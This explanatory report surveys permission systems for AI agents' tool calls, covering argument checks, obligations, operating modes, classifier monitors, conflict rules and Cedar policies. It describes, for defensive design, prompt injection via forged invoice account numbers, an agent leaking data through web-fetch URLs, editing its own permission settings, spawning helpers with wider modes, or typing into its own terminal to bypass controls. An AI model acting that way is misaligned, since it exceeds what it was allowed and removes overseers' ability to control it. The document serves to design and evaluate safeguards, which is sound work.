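The model supplies both arguments and declared purposes, but checking the arguments gives much stronger protection. An attacker who gets the model to enter €480 can't make the bank send €5,000, as long as the software sends exactly the call it checked. Checking a declared purpose offers no such protection, as AgentCap's licences showed.

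Some systems record the model's reasons for a tool call but don't use them to decide whether to allow it. The agent in *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) has to give a rationale with every tool call, and the software stores it in the agent's memory.

A separate model could judge whether the stated reason is true. *Sapien* (2026) presents a policy language in which a policy author can write a condition in ordinary words and have a language model with a narrow task decide whether it is met. For example, the model could check whether a payment matches the attached invoice. This would probably catch careless mistakes, but a well-forged invoice might deceive that model as well.

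Information about the user should come from outside the agent. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a standard way for software to request a decision from a policy engine. The OpenID Foundation announced its adoption in January (*Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026). A request names a subject, an action and a resource, and may add context such as the time of day. Gazitt and colleagues note that many policy engines keep no records and rely on the calling software to send every relevant fact. If that software sends the wrong department or an old group membership, the engine will base its decision on that error, even if the rule is correct.

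The subject may be a person or a machine. When an employee asks the shared company agent for everyone's salary, the software has to send the engine the employee's identity as well as the agent's. If it names only the agent as the subject, the engine can't check what the employee may see.

Conditions on session state require a record of what has happened so far. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), ordinary access control often considers only the agent and the type of action, whereas a rule about earlier steps can take effect only while the agent is running. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes an agent that keeps facts from tool results and its conversation with the user in a separate ledger. Software checks this ledger before any call that changes something, so a rule doesn't depend on the model's memory. The agents became more consistent in tests on four customer-service domains.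 But if an attacker has altered a tool result, the ledger may contain the false value too.

Source conditions are harder to build, because the software has to work out which input led to each argument. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which records messages, tool calls and results in a graph and links events that may depend on one another. These links are uncertain because the graph does not show which sentence in the model's context led it to an account number. If the software links every payment to every email the assistant has read, the firm will refuse many legitimate payments, but drawing too few links may let a forged account number through.

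If each account number is labelled with its source, the firm can write the rules that Progent's grammar could not express. One rule denies a payment if the number appears only in emails or their attachments. It has to cover attachments because invoices usually arrive that way. Another rule requires the owner's confirmation if the number appears in the owner's request but not on the supplier list. The assistant must not be able to edit that list, for the same reason that no model may update ScopeGate's policy.

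The rule still needs a trustworthy way to check that a payment is for an invoice. The firm could require a matching entry in its accounting system, made by an employee, with the same payee and amount. The rule would then rely on a record the model can't write instead of the purpose the model declares. The check would also catch a known supplier's invoice that had been altered from €480 to €495, which the other conditions would allow.

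### Why typed arguments are safer than command text

The condition on the amount is reliable partly because the payment tool has a separate field for the amount that accepts only numbers, so every payment is either within the limit or over it. A tool that runs commands usually accepts a single piece of text containing the program, its options and its target. The same action can be written in many ways, and a condition has to cover all of them.

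Sigdel and Baral's example policy contains both kinds of condition. For file tools, the path must begin with the agent's working folder, and deleting a folder with all its contents requires approval. For the command tool, a list of text patterns blocks dangerous commands. One pattern catches `rm -rf` followed by the root directory, a command that deletes everything on the machine. But the pattern does not match `rm -fr`, which has the same effect. An attacker could also save the command in a script and run it.

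Adding more patterns helps, but the list will never be complete. Narrow tools with typed arguments, such as one that deletes a single named file, are safer. The problem is worse when a firm gives its assistant both send_money and a command tool with access to the bank's credential, because the assistant could contact the bank directly from the command line, and no rule on send_money would apply.

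Many typed fields still contain text, which software can compare incorrectly. If the working folder is called "repo", a check that only compares the start of the path would also accept a path into a neighbouring folder called "repo-old". The software should therefore work out which folder a path leads to before comparing it. Account numbers can also appear with or without spaces. That difference could let a thief's account past a rule that forbids listed numbers, while a rule that allows only listed numbers would at worst refuse a valid account by mistake.

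Sigdel and Baral tested how much argument conditions add. They replayed prepared sequences of tool calls with simulated tools, altered some calls to make them unsafe, and introduced faults such as timeouts. No language model took part. Each of five rule sets ran 45 times:

| Rule set | Unsafe actions blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0% | 35.6% |
| Checks on argument types only | 0% | 35.6% |
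| Allowed and forbidden tools | 0% | 35.6% |
| Argument conditions and budgets added | 59.7% | 13.3% |
| Approvals and redaction added | 68.1% | 6.7% |

Rules that only choose between tools blocked nothing, presumably because the unsafe calls used tools that the policy allowed. A payment to a forged account number, for example, would use an allowed payment tool. Type checks also blocked nothing, which is harder to explain, because the altered calls included an invalid timeout, such as the word "fast", that a type check ought to catch. Perhaps the measure did not count such mistakes as unsafe.

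The test used a fixed sequence of calls, which can't respond to a refusal, whereas an agent can look for another way. It also combined argument conditions with budgets, so it can't separate their effects. The results support checking a call's arguments, but the large fall in completed tasks is a poor guide to how much such rules would disrupt work in a real office.

### Duties that follow from a permission

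Suppose the owner adds another instruction: "After each payment above €500, send the receipt to the bookkeeper the same day." This is an obligation, something that must happen because the firm allowed an action. Allowing or denying the payment does not fulfil it.

*APIA* (2021) describes a policy language by Gelfond and Lobo that defines compliance separately for authorizations and obligations. Let *A* be the set of actions an agent takes at a given point. The agent complies with an obligation to do *a* only if *a* ∈ *A*, and with an obligation not to do *a* only if *a* ∉ *A*. A gateway can stop a forbidden payment when the call arrives, but when a required receipt is missing there is no call to check, so something else has to detect the omission.

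Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, built AgenticRei for rules of this kind. "Deontic" refers to the logic of what someone may, must or must not do. Their language has four basic kinds of statement:

- A permission allows an action.
- A prohibition forbids one.
- An obligation requires one.
- A dispensation releases the agent from an obligation.

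In one AgenticRei example, an agent may install software on a managed computer but must then notify the chief information security officer. AgenticRei intercepts the call and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. The policy engine then permits or refuses the call, and it refuses if no rule applies or an internal error occurs. If the engine permits the installation, AgenticRei registers the duty to notify the officer and adds a description of that duty to the tool's result, where the model can read it. A separate component tracks the deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

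Refusing a forbidden call doesn't depend on the model, but fulfilling a duty does. An agent can ignore the duty's text or forget it during a long task, and by then the software is already installed. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this distinction. AgenticRei guarantees that the duty is recorded, then monitors whether the agent fulfils it.

The payment example combines all four kinds of statement. An agent may not make high-value payments on its own, but a credential from the treasury overrides this prohibition. If the agent makes a payment under that approval, it must file a report with a US financial authority within 15 days. A dispensation removes this duty if the other party is exempt.

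The printed rules don't quite match this description. The paper's text requires a report only for payments above a regulatory threshold, but the permission contains no threshold, so every payment with treasury approval would have to be reported. The policy also refuses anything it doesn't explicitly permit, and it has no permission for ordinary payments without approval, so the agent couldn't pay a small bill unless another policy allowed it. The approval condition checks only who issued the credential, not which payment it was for. These faults are easy to correct, but specialists in the language wrote the example, and a small firm would have to write its rules without such specialists. Joshi and colleagues themselves describe writing such policies as work for experts in both governance and logic.

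They argue that production policy engines mostly can't express rules like these. Their abstract lists Rego and Cedar, two widely used policy languages, and XACML, an older OASIS standard, among systems that handle only permissions and prohibitions. This is wrong for XACML, which lets policy writers attach obligations to a decision. The policy engine returns these obligations to the software that enforces the decision. A message on an OASIS mailing list, *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, quotes a draft of the standard under which this software must deny access unless it understands and can fulfil every obligation. Axiomatics, which sells authorization software, also documents mandatory obligations in its policy language ALFA.

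Joshi and colleagues' review of earlier work is more accurate than their abstract. In the review, they acknowledge that XACML has obligations but object that these are instructions to the enforcing software, with no management of what happens afterwards. webfarmr.eu's *What is a XACML Obligation?* quotes the standard's definition, under which the enforcing software should carry out the obligation in conjunction with the decision. A report due in 15 days does not fit this definition well. A company could make the enforcing software open a task in another system, but that system would have to track the deadline.

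The claim about credentials from named issuers is also too broad if it includes XACML. One of OASIS's sample requests includes a doctor's role and the name of the organisation that issued it, so a policy can use that information. Joshi and colleagues' claims about dispensations and about tracking duties after the action are stronger. They also say that Rego and Cedar have no construct for obligations, so policy authors have to check for past events with separate rules.

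The newer interface from Gazitt and colleagues lets a policy engine return obligations with its decision, but still leaves their format and meaning to each implementation. Software that can't interpret this additional information may refuse the call, but doesn't have to. Two products can therefore follow the same standard even though one requires a receipt for a payment and the other doesn't.

Joshi and colleagues support AgenticRei with worked examples and a prototype, which they did not test on any benchmark. In early measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The prototype only simulates credential checks, by comparing the issuer's name with a trusted list. Joshi and colleagues have shown that the language can express duties, but not how reliably agents fulfil them.

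The gateway can send the bookkeeper's receipt as soon as the bank confirms the payment, so the firm doesn't need to rely on the assistant for this. XACML's obligations work in much the same way. The firm would need AgenticRei's approach for duties that take judgement or time, such as getting a supplier to correct a faulty invoice by the end of the month.

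## How modes change what the same rules permit

The firm's rules set one outcome for each kind of payment, but the owner may want different outcomes at different times. During an audit, the assistant should only read. In the assistant's first weeks, the owner may want to approve every payment, and later may let it pay small bills overnight. A mode is a named operating state, such as read-only, review or autonomous, that changes many permissions at once without anyone rewriting the rules.

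### Two ways for a mode to work

One design gives each mode its own rules. If *D* is the function that decides a call and *R*ₘ is the set of rules for mode *m*, then

decision = *D*(call, *R*ₘ).

An engineer can write a separate list for each mode, or a single list in which some rules carry a condition such as "mode = autonomous". For the office assistant, the rules might have these effects:

| Call | Read-only | Review | Autonomous |
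|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Check the balance | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Pay a listed supplier up to €500 | Deny | Ask | Allow |
| Pay a listed supplier more than €500 | Deny | Ask | Ask |
| Pay someone the owner named who is not on the list | Deny | Ask | Ask |
| Pay someone named only in an email | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Email a listed supplier | Deny | Ask | Allow |
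| Email anyone else | Deny | Ask | Ask |
| Edit its own settings | Deny | Deny | Deny |

The payments in the autonomous column follow the owner's original instructions. No mode lets the assistant edit its settings, because those settings include the mode.

The other design keeps one set of rules, *R*, and changes what their effects mean:

decision = *f*ₘ(*D*(call, *R*)).

In review mode, *f* leaves every effect unchanged. In autonomous mode, it changes "ask" to "allow" and leaves the other two effects unchanged. Suppose the firm writes only the review column and relies on this translation. Switching to autonomous mode then removes the approval requirement from five kinds of call, compared with two in the table. The assistant could pay €900 to a listed supplier or email the bank balance to a stranger without approval, because the review column marks both calls "ask".

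This design is easier to maintain, since a new tool needs one entry instead of three. But "ask" can mean two things. The owner may want to be asked about large payments every time, and about small ones only until the assistant has proved reliable. A single effect can't express both, so anyone who writes an "ask" rule has to know how every mode handles it.

### Agentao's order of checks

*Agentao* describes software that runs an agent on the user's own machine, inside a host application. It uses the first design, with some checks that no mode can switch off. Its decision function takes the tool, the arguments, the state of the session and the policy:

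*D* : *T* × *A* × *Σ* × *P* → {allow, prompt, deny}

"Prompt" means asking a person. Each rule consists of three tests and an outcome, written ⟨*q*ₙ, *q*ₐ, *q*ₛ, *o*⟩. It applies if the tool's name passes *q*ₙ, the arguments pass *q*ₐ and the session's state passes *q*ₛ. The state includes the mode, so *q*ₛ can limit a rule to certain modes.

Agentao has four modes:

- **Read-only** allows reading and searching and denies everything else.
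- **Workspace-write** allows controlled edits to a project's files, prompts for broad commands or network access, and denies destructive commands.
- **Full-access** allows ordinary tools but keeps the checks on high-risk actions.
- **Plan** allows safe inspection and planning, but no writing to files or memory.

When the model proposes a call, Agentao works through the following steps and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

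1. If the call fails a fixed safety check, deny it.
2. If the mode is read-only and the tool isn't marked as read-only, deny it.
3. If a restriction for this particular run matches, deny it.
4. If a rule from the user or the host application matches, return that rule's outcome.
5. If one of the mode's preset rules matches, return that rule's outcome.
6. Otherwise, prompt if the tool is marked as needing confirmation, and allow the call if it isn't.

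The order matters because the first answer is final. Suppose the owner starts a run to sort the March invoices and forbids payments for that run, but has left the assistant in full-access mode. Agentao reaches the restriction in step 3 and denies any payment. If the presets came first, full-access mode would allow the payment before Agentao reached the restriction. The fixed checks come even earlier because they cover actions that no user's rule or mode should permit. Restrictions for a run can only deny actions, so they never give the agent more access.

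In the published procedure, read-only mode is stronger than plan mode. In read-only mode, step 2 denies every tool that isn't marked as read-only, before Agentao applies the user's rules. Plan mode's ban on writing files is only a preset in step 5, so a user's standing rule that allows file edits would override it in step 4. An engineer could close this gap by enforcing plan mode in step 2 as well.

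Step 6 is also fairly permissive. Agentao allows a call that matches no rule unless somebody marked the tool as needing confirmation, whereas Progent blocks it. Read-only mode also depends on how tools are labelled. An agent can leak the bank balance through a harmless-looking tool that fetches web pages, by hiding the balance in the address it requests. The procedure is only as reliable as the tools' labels, and Agentao's developers claim no formal safety guarantee.

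### What "ask" means in deployed products

Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for keeping cloud services running, uses the second design. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, a call that matches an "ask" rule waits for a person in Review mode but goes ahead automatically in Autonomous mode, while a "deny" rule blocks the call in both. If an administrator writes an "ask" rule for a command that restarts a live service, the agent can therefore run that command in Autonomous mode without anyone approving it.

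Microsoft lets administrators keep the check by attaching hooks, which are scripts or language models that evaluate a call before the rules apply. If a hook returns "ask", a person has to approve the call in either mode. A hook that returns "allow" overrides even a global "deny", though the system logs every override.

GitLab, a software development platform, is more cautious. *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature that lets administrators set each tool to Always Allow, Always Ask or Always Deny. GitLab calls these settings modes, but each applies to only one tool, so no single switch loosens the rules for all of them. By default, the agent can read freely but must ask before it writes or deletes. According to the documentation, a tool with no rule at any level also defaults to Always Allow, so an administrator would be wise to test this before relying on the defaults.

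Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six modes. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes them as a baseline, with rules for particular tools on top:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the working folder and run read-only commands |
| acceptEdits | Also edit, move and delete files in that folder |
| plan | Read and explore, but not edit until the user approves a plan |
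| auto | Routine work, plus whatever a second model approves |
| dontAsk | Whatever needs no approval in Manual mode or has approval in advance |
| bypassPermissions | Almost anything |

In auto mode, the second model, called the classifier, blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, reach unfamiliar systems or seem to result from hostile text. In effect, it estimates whether a call lies outside *T(q)*, the set of actions the request needs. When Claude Code runs the classifier itself, it removes tool results from the classifier's input, so an instruction hidden in a file can't reach the classifier directly. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

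Modes also change which of Claude Code's rules take effect. Deny rules apply in every mode. Auto mode suspends allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python command, because a rule written to avoid prompts would otherwise let dangerous commands skip the classifier. It restores these rules when the user leaves the mode. In bypassPermissions mode, allow rules have no effect, because Claude Code applies the mode before it checks them. A user who has allowed only two commands gets no protection from that list, since the mode approves nearly everything else as well.

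OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings for its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox is a boundary enforced by the operating system, and the approval policy determines when Codex stops to ask for approval. The sandbox can be read-only, allow edits in the current project, or be turned off. Under the "untrusted" approval policy, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it asks before crossing the sandbox boundary, and under "never", it does not ask.

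Distinguishing the sandbox from the approval policy prevents a common confusion between never asking for approval and allowing everything. With a read-only sandbox and the policy "never", Codex can only read files. OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines full access as "never" combined with no sandbox. OpenAI has since packaged the settings into modes. Its Chinese-language guide to permissions, *权限*, lists asking for approval, automatic review and full access. Automatic review sends requests to a reviewing agent instead of the user but does not change the sandbox.

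These products therefore treat a call that would normally need approval in quite different ways:

| Product and setting | What happens to the call |
|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent, Autonomous | It runs |
| Claude Code, auto | The classifier decides, but explicit "ask" rules still go to the user |
| Claude Code, dontAsk | Claude Code denies it |
| Codex, automatic review | A reviewing agent decides |
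| Codex, "never" with a sandbox | It can't cross the sandbox boundary |

Denying such calls is the better default for payments. If the office assistant works overnight, a denial might delay a payment until morning, but running the call might lose the money. For an agent that repairs a failing website at night, a delay could do more harm than a mistake, which may be why Microsoft chose differently.

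### When the surroundings determine the mode

The right mode sometimes depends more on where the agent is working than on what the user prefers. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robots that receive new versions of their skills. Its system can reject a new version, test it in isolation, run it alongside the old one without giving it control, activate it, or activate it provisionally with the option to roll back.

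The decision depends partly on a deployment profile, which records whether the robot is in a simulation, in the real world, or in a space it shares with people. A new version of a grasping skill might pass in simulation and fail in the shared space, although the skill and the written policy are the same. A dropped object does no harm in simulation but could injure someone in a shared room.

Qin and colleagues tested their checks over six rounds of upgrades to a simulated robot arm. When the system installed every new version at once, unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With the checks there were none, but task success was 67.4% rather than 72.9%. The test covered the whole upgrade procedure, so it doesn't show how much the profiles contributed. The checks also apply to upgrades, whereas the other systems here decide on individual tool calls.

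Similarly, if the firm tries out the office assistant on the bank's test system, where no real money moves, the assistant could run in autonomous mode from the first day. But the software should identify the system from the bank address that the credential opens. If the software relied on the assistant to report which system it was using, an attacker would only have to convince the assistant that the live account was a test.

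### Changing the mode is a privileged action

A mode change can give an attacker more power than any single tool. In the reachability model, an agent that can switch itself to autonomous mode also has every power that mode allows. The firm should therefore protect the switch at least as well as the most dangerous tool call it unlocks.

In Claude Code, the user can change modes during a session by pressing a key, and switching to auto mode requires no confirmation. The user can switch to bypassPermissions only if the session started with it enabled. Some approvals also change the mode. When a plan is ready, one option approves it and switches the session to auto mode, or to bypassPermissions if that is enabled. This is convenient, but it makes the user decide whether the plan is good and how closely to supervise the work in a single choice.

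Organisations can limit which modes their users can choose. Anthropic lets administrators turn off auto mode and bypassPermissions through managed settings. For Codex, *Permission Profiles End-to-End* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two kinds of central configuration, managed defaults that users can change and requirements that they can't override. OpenAI applies such requirements to its own staff. The configuration in *Running Codex safely* permits only the read-only sandbox and the one that allows project edits, so nobody covered by it can choose full access.

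A wide mode should also expire automatically, as a licence does. Claude Code users can set a starting mode for one session or as the default for all new ones, but a session may last for hours. An owner who wants bills paid overnight would be safer with an autonomous mode that returns to review at eight in the morning. Withdrawing a mode must also affect work in progress. Before version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, a session in auto mode stayed in it until the session ended, even if an administrator had turned the mode off. Current versions leave auto mode when the new setting arrives. If the user switches modes while the classifier is checking an action, Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode wouldn't have required the check.

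An agent that starts other agents could get around its mode by giving a helper a wider one. The rule of attenuation suggests that a helper's mode should never be wider than its parent's. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any mode written into a helper's own definition and applies the same checks to each of the helper's actions as to its parent's. By default, the classifier also blocks the agent from launching a separate autonomous agent with its approvals switched off.

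The setting itself must be somewhere the agent can't write. Anthropic points out that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so instructions in a prompt can't change them. But an agent that can edit files may be able to change the rules by editing its own configuration. Codex makes its configuration folder within the project read-only, even when the agent can edit everything around it. Claude Code treats its own configuration as a protected path, and an ordinary allow rule can't approve changes to it in advance. In bypassPermissions mode, however, the agent can write to these files without a prompt. An agent could also send keystrokes to its own terminal window to operate the controls as a person would, so the classifier blocks this.

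Programmers often download projects that other people created, and these may include settings for the agent. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex loads these settings only if the user trusts the project. Claude Code ignores project settings that would start it in auto mode or bypassPermissions, but it accepts the other modes. A downloaded project could therefore start a terminal session in acceptEdits, where the agent edits and deletes the project's files without asking.

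### How carefully people read approval prompts

The main argument for modes is that people can't pay attention to hundreds of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" without looking closely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so that figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do object when a decision seems worth their time.

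Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By mid-2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, and almost half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run any code. An earlier Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that even new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions.

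Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

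People are probably more careful in their own work than the testers were, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destroyed file wouldn't have harmed them. The comparison also measures only missed dangers, so a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Still, the gap is so large that a more realistic test would probably reduce it without reversing it.

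Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker, because users chose their own modes and a language model graded the sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users who chose manual approval may have had riskier work.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. In bypassPermissions mode, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without auto mode's classifier. The mode made a larger difference in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. These figures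 date from July 2026, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approvals but wants more independent confirmation. He notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubts that any version could stop an attack in which a project's ordinary-looking test instructions include installing a malicious package. The command would look like a normal part of the task.

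The case against modes is that one switch changes many permissions at once. An owner who is tired of approving €40 payments may switch the assistant to autonomous mode and, without thinking about it, also let it email suppliers unsupervised. A mode's name can also mislead. In an interactive terminal session where bypassPermissions is available, the model still has instructions not to edit files in Claude Code's plan mode, but any edit it attempts goes through without an approval prompt. A user who goes by the name "plan" would reasonably expect the software to block the edit.

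Setting each tool separately, as GitLab does, avoids this problem but brings back the prompts, and many people would probably respond by writing broad rules, as Claude Code users do. For most users, a few modes are probably the better compromise, with some actions denied in all of them. The owner of the small firm could let the assistant pay listed suppliers up to €500 and receive only a handful of approval requests a week. But even the testers who had seen few prompts missed more than four out of five dangerous commands, so the owner won't reliably catch dangerous requests just because the assistant asks less often. Payments to an account number found only in an email should therefore still be denied in every mode.

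## How conflicting rules are resolved and policies checked

A firm that denies a risky call in every mode is safe only if no other rule can overturn the denial. One call can match several rules, and the software needs a method for choosing between them. Suppose the firm has three rules for the assistant's email tool:

1. Allow email.
2. Ask the owner if the recipient is outside the firm.
3. Deny email if the assistant has read personal data in this session.

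The assistant reads a freelancer's invoice, which includes her home address, and then proposes an email to the firm's accountant, who works elsewhere. All three rules match, and each has a different effect.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

The software can check deny rules first, use the first matching rule in a list, prefer the most specific rule, or apply the strictest effect. The last column shows what happens to the same email if the firm removes the third rule.

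| Method | All three rules | Without the deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deny first, then allow, then ask | Deny | Allow |
| First match, in the order listed | Allow | Allow |
| First match, in the reverse order | Deny | Ask |
| Most specific first | Ask or deny | Ask |
| Strictest wins | Deny | Ask |

Deny-first and strictest-wins give the same result whenever a deny rule matches. They can differ when only allow and ask rules match, because deny-first doesn't specify which of those two takes precedence.

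First-match evaluation makes exceptions easy to add, since the owner can put a rule for the accountant at the top of the list. But a new rule at the top can also override an unchanged deny rule further down, so a reviewer has to read the rules in order.

Under most-specific-first, both of the narrower rules override the general permission to email. Neither of those two is a special case of the other, because an email to a supplier in an ordinary session matches only the second rule, and an email to a colleague after reading the invoice matches only the third. The software therefore needs a tie-breaker. SEAGENT, the defence that Ji and colleagues built, starts with the rules that name more kinds of participant explicitly and use fewer wildcards, then applies the first one that matches.

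When SEAGENT prompts a user about a call, the user can choose "Always allow this pattern", which adds a very specific allow rule with priority over others. Because SEAGENT stops at the first matching rule, this exception could also override a broader deny rule that the firm adds later.

Strictest-wins is the safest of the four, because an allow rule can never undo an ask or deny rule. But exceptions take more work. To exempt the accountant, the owner has to rewrite both of the stricter rules. A small firm with few rules can probably manage this, but in a company with hundreds of rules from different departments, one careless deny rule may stop a lot of ordinary work.

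### When allow outranks ask

Azure SRE Agent uses the order in the table's first row. According to Microsoft, a call that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule runs immediately, even in Review mode. Without the deny rule, a system using this order would send the accountant's email without asking, even though the owner wrote a rule specifically for outside recipients.

Microsoft chose this order so that users can skip approval for a tool they have already checked. Administrators set allow, ask and deny rules for the whole agent, and any user can add allow rules for a single conversation. Users can therefore override an administrator's ask rules, but not the deny rules. A user who allows the pattern `*`, which matches every tool, overrides all the ask rules for that conversation.

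A firm with such a system should write its rules so that the allow and ask rules don't overlap. If the allow rule covers only email to colleagues, an email to the accountant matches only the ask rule. Azure's own rules can test arguments only for tools that run commands, so for an ordinary email tool the firm would have to check the recipient in a hook.

Another Microsoft product, the Agent Governance Toolkit, resolves conflicts differently. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a package that connects the toolkit to Strands, a separate framework for building agents. The toolkit checks deny rules first, then "steer" rules, which send the agent guidance instead of running the call, and then allow rules. If the firm wrote its second rule as a steer rule, the general permission to email couldn't override it.

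Progent lets an organisation add fixed policies that apply to every task, alongside the rules a model writes for each task. It checks the fixed policy first and uses the task's rules only if no fixed rule matches, so a fixed "allow email" rule overrides a task rule that forbids outside recipients. Shi and colleagues claim that the combined policy never allows a call that the fixed policy alone would not allow. The procedure printed in their paper doesn't guarantee this, because a call that matches no fixed rule goes on to the task's rules, which may allow it. The procedure guarantees only that task rules can't allow a call that the fixed policy explicitly forbids. An organisation should therefore use the fixed policy mainly for prohibitions.

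### When no rule matches

Suppose the firm gives the assistant a calendar tool but forgets to write a rule for it. Cedar, the policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), would deny every call to the tool, while SEAGENT would allow them all.

SEAGENT's default of allowing any action that no rule matches suits its rules, which describe known attacks, such as a path from untrusted outside material to a tool that changes something sensitive. Everything else is presumably ordinary work. But the default also allows attacks that nobody has described and attacks that use a mislabelled tool.

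If tools are denied by default, the calendar tool doesn't work until someone writes a rule, and a person in a hurry may write one that is far too broad. Default denial is still usually safer, because people soon complain about a missing permission, whereas nobody may notice a missing prohibition until an attacker uses it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance by specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who call default denial of tool calls the most critical design pattern for agent security. AWS sells a product that does this, but the argument for default denial doesn't depend on AWS's interests.

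The default can also change what a rule does. One rule in the documentation for Microsoft's toolkit allows email if the session's call count is below five. It works as a limit only because the toolkit denies calls that match no rule. SEAGENT allows such calls by default, so under the same rule it would still let emails through after the count reached five.

### Cedar

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present a language with only two effects, permit and forbid. Each policy has an effect, a scope that can name a user, an action and a resource, and optional conditions. Cedar allows a request if

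(at least one permit policy matches) and (no forbid policy matches),

and otherwise denies it. The order of the policies doesn't matter.

Cedar has no effect for asking a person, so the firm has to treat the owner's approval as a fact that the surrounding software supplies. The three email rules might then look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
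  when { context.recipient_is_external }
  unless { context.owner_approved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
  when { context.personal_data_read };
```

When Cedar denies the email to the accountant, the software can ask the owner for approval and resubmit the request with that approval recorded. Her approval lifts only the first prohibition, so Cedar denies the email again under the second. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* warns that an "unless" clause on a forbid policy never grants permission. Without the permit policy in the first line, the assistant couldn't send any email, even with the owner's approval.

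Errors weaken this cautious design because, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. If the software forgets to supply the field `personal_data_read`, Cedar skips the last policy, and an approved email can go out after the assistant has read personal data. The firm could avoid this by moving the test into the permit policy, so that Cedar permits email only when the field is present and false.

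Cedar's validator catches many such mistakes before anyone uses the policy. It compares the policy with a schema, which lists the application's actions and the fields each request may contain. It reports misspelled fields, comparisons between the wrong types of value, and policies that read an optional field without first checking that it exists. But it can't detect when the software leaves out a field that the schema lists as always present.

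Cutler and colleagues also wrote a mathematical model of Cedar and proved its main properties with Lean, a program that checks proofs. One is that a matching forbid policy always leads to a denial. The proofs exposed several bugs, and random tests that compared the model with the working software found nearly two dozen more. The proofs show that Cedar combines policies as its documentation describes, but they don't show whether a particular firm's policies are sensible.

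### Rego, XACML and the price of expressive power

Open Policy Agent is an open-source policy engine, and its language, Rego, is much more flexible than Cedar. Rego derives conclusions from facts and rules and has no built-in allow or deny, so the firm could define "ask" as a third outcome and write its own order of precedence. Another engineer would then have to read the rules closely to learn that order.

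The firm would also have to choose its own default. In Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, a query that matches nothing returns "undefined", which is neither permission nor refusal. Styra's *Rego Keyword* shows how to add a line that turns this into a denial. Without that line, the result depends on how the calling software treats an undefined answer.

XACML, the older standard, has built-in permit and deny effects but lets each policy's author choose how to combine its rules, for example by letting denials override permits or by using the first rule that applies. This lets departments with different needs share a system, but a reader has to know which method each policy uses. XACML is also written in XML, a verbose format that Cutler and colleagues call hard to read.

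The more flexible a policy language is, the harder its policies are to analyse automatically. Cedar leaves out general loops, offers only simple text matching and keeps no memory between requests. These limits let a program translate any valid Cedar policy into a logical formula and reliably answer questions about it. Cutler and colleagues expect an analyser for Rego to be difficult to build, because Rego is based on Datalog and no algorithm can always determine whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. Like the result of Harrison and colleagues, this doesn't rule out checking one simple policy. Researchers have built analysers for parts of XACML, but at least one of these analysers could miss real problems and report false ones.

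Because of Cedar's limits, other software has to record that the assistant has read personal data, and an analysis of the policy doesn't cover that software.

Cedar was also faster in tests by Cutler and colleagues. For a document-sharing application, its median decision time stayed between 4 and 5 microseconds as the amount of data grew, while Rego's rose from 76 to 676. Most of the paper's authors worked at Amazon, and the examples favoured Cedar because they relied on nested groups, which Rego doesn't support directly. For agents, the ability to analyse policies is a much better reason to prefer Cedar than its speed, which should hardly matter because even 676 microseconds is negligible beside the time a language model takes to choose an action.

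### Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS uses Cedar to control agents' tools in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS announced the feature in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). A gateway sits between the agent and its remote tools. Once a company attaches a set of policies, the gateway blocks every call that the policies don't permit.

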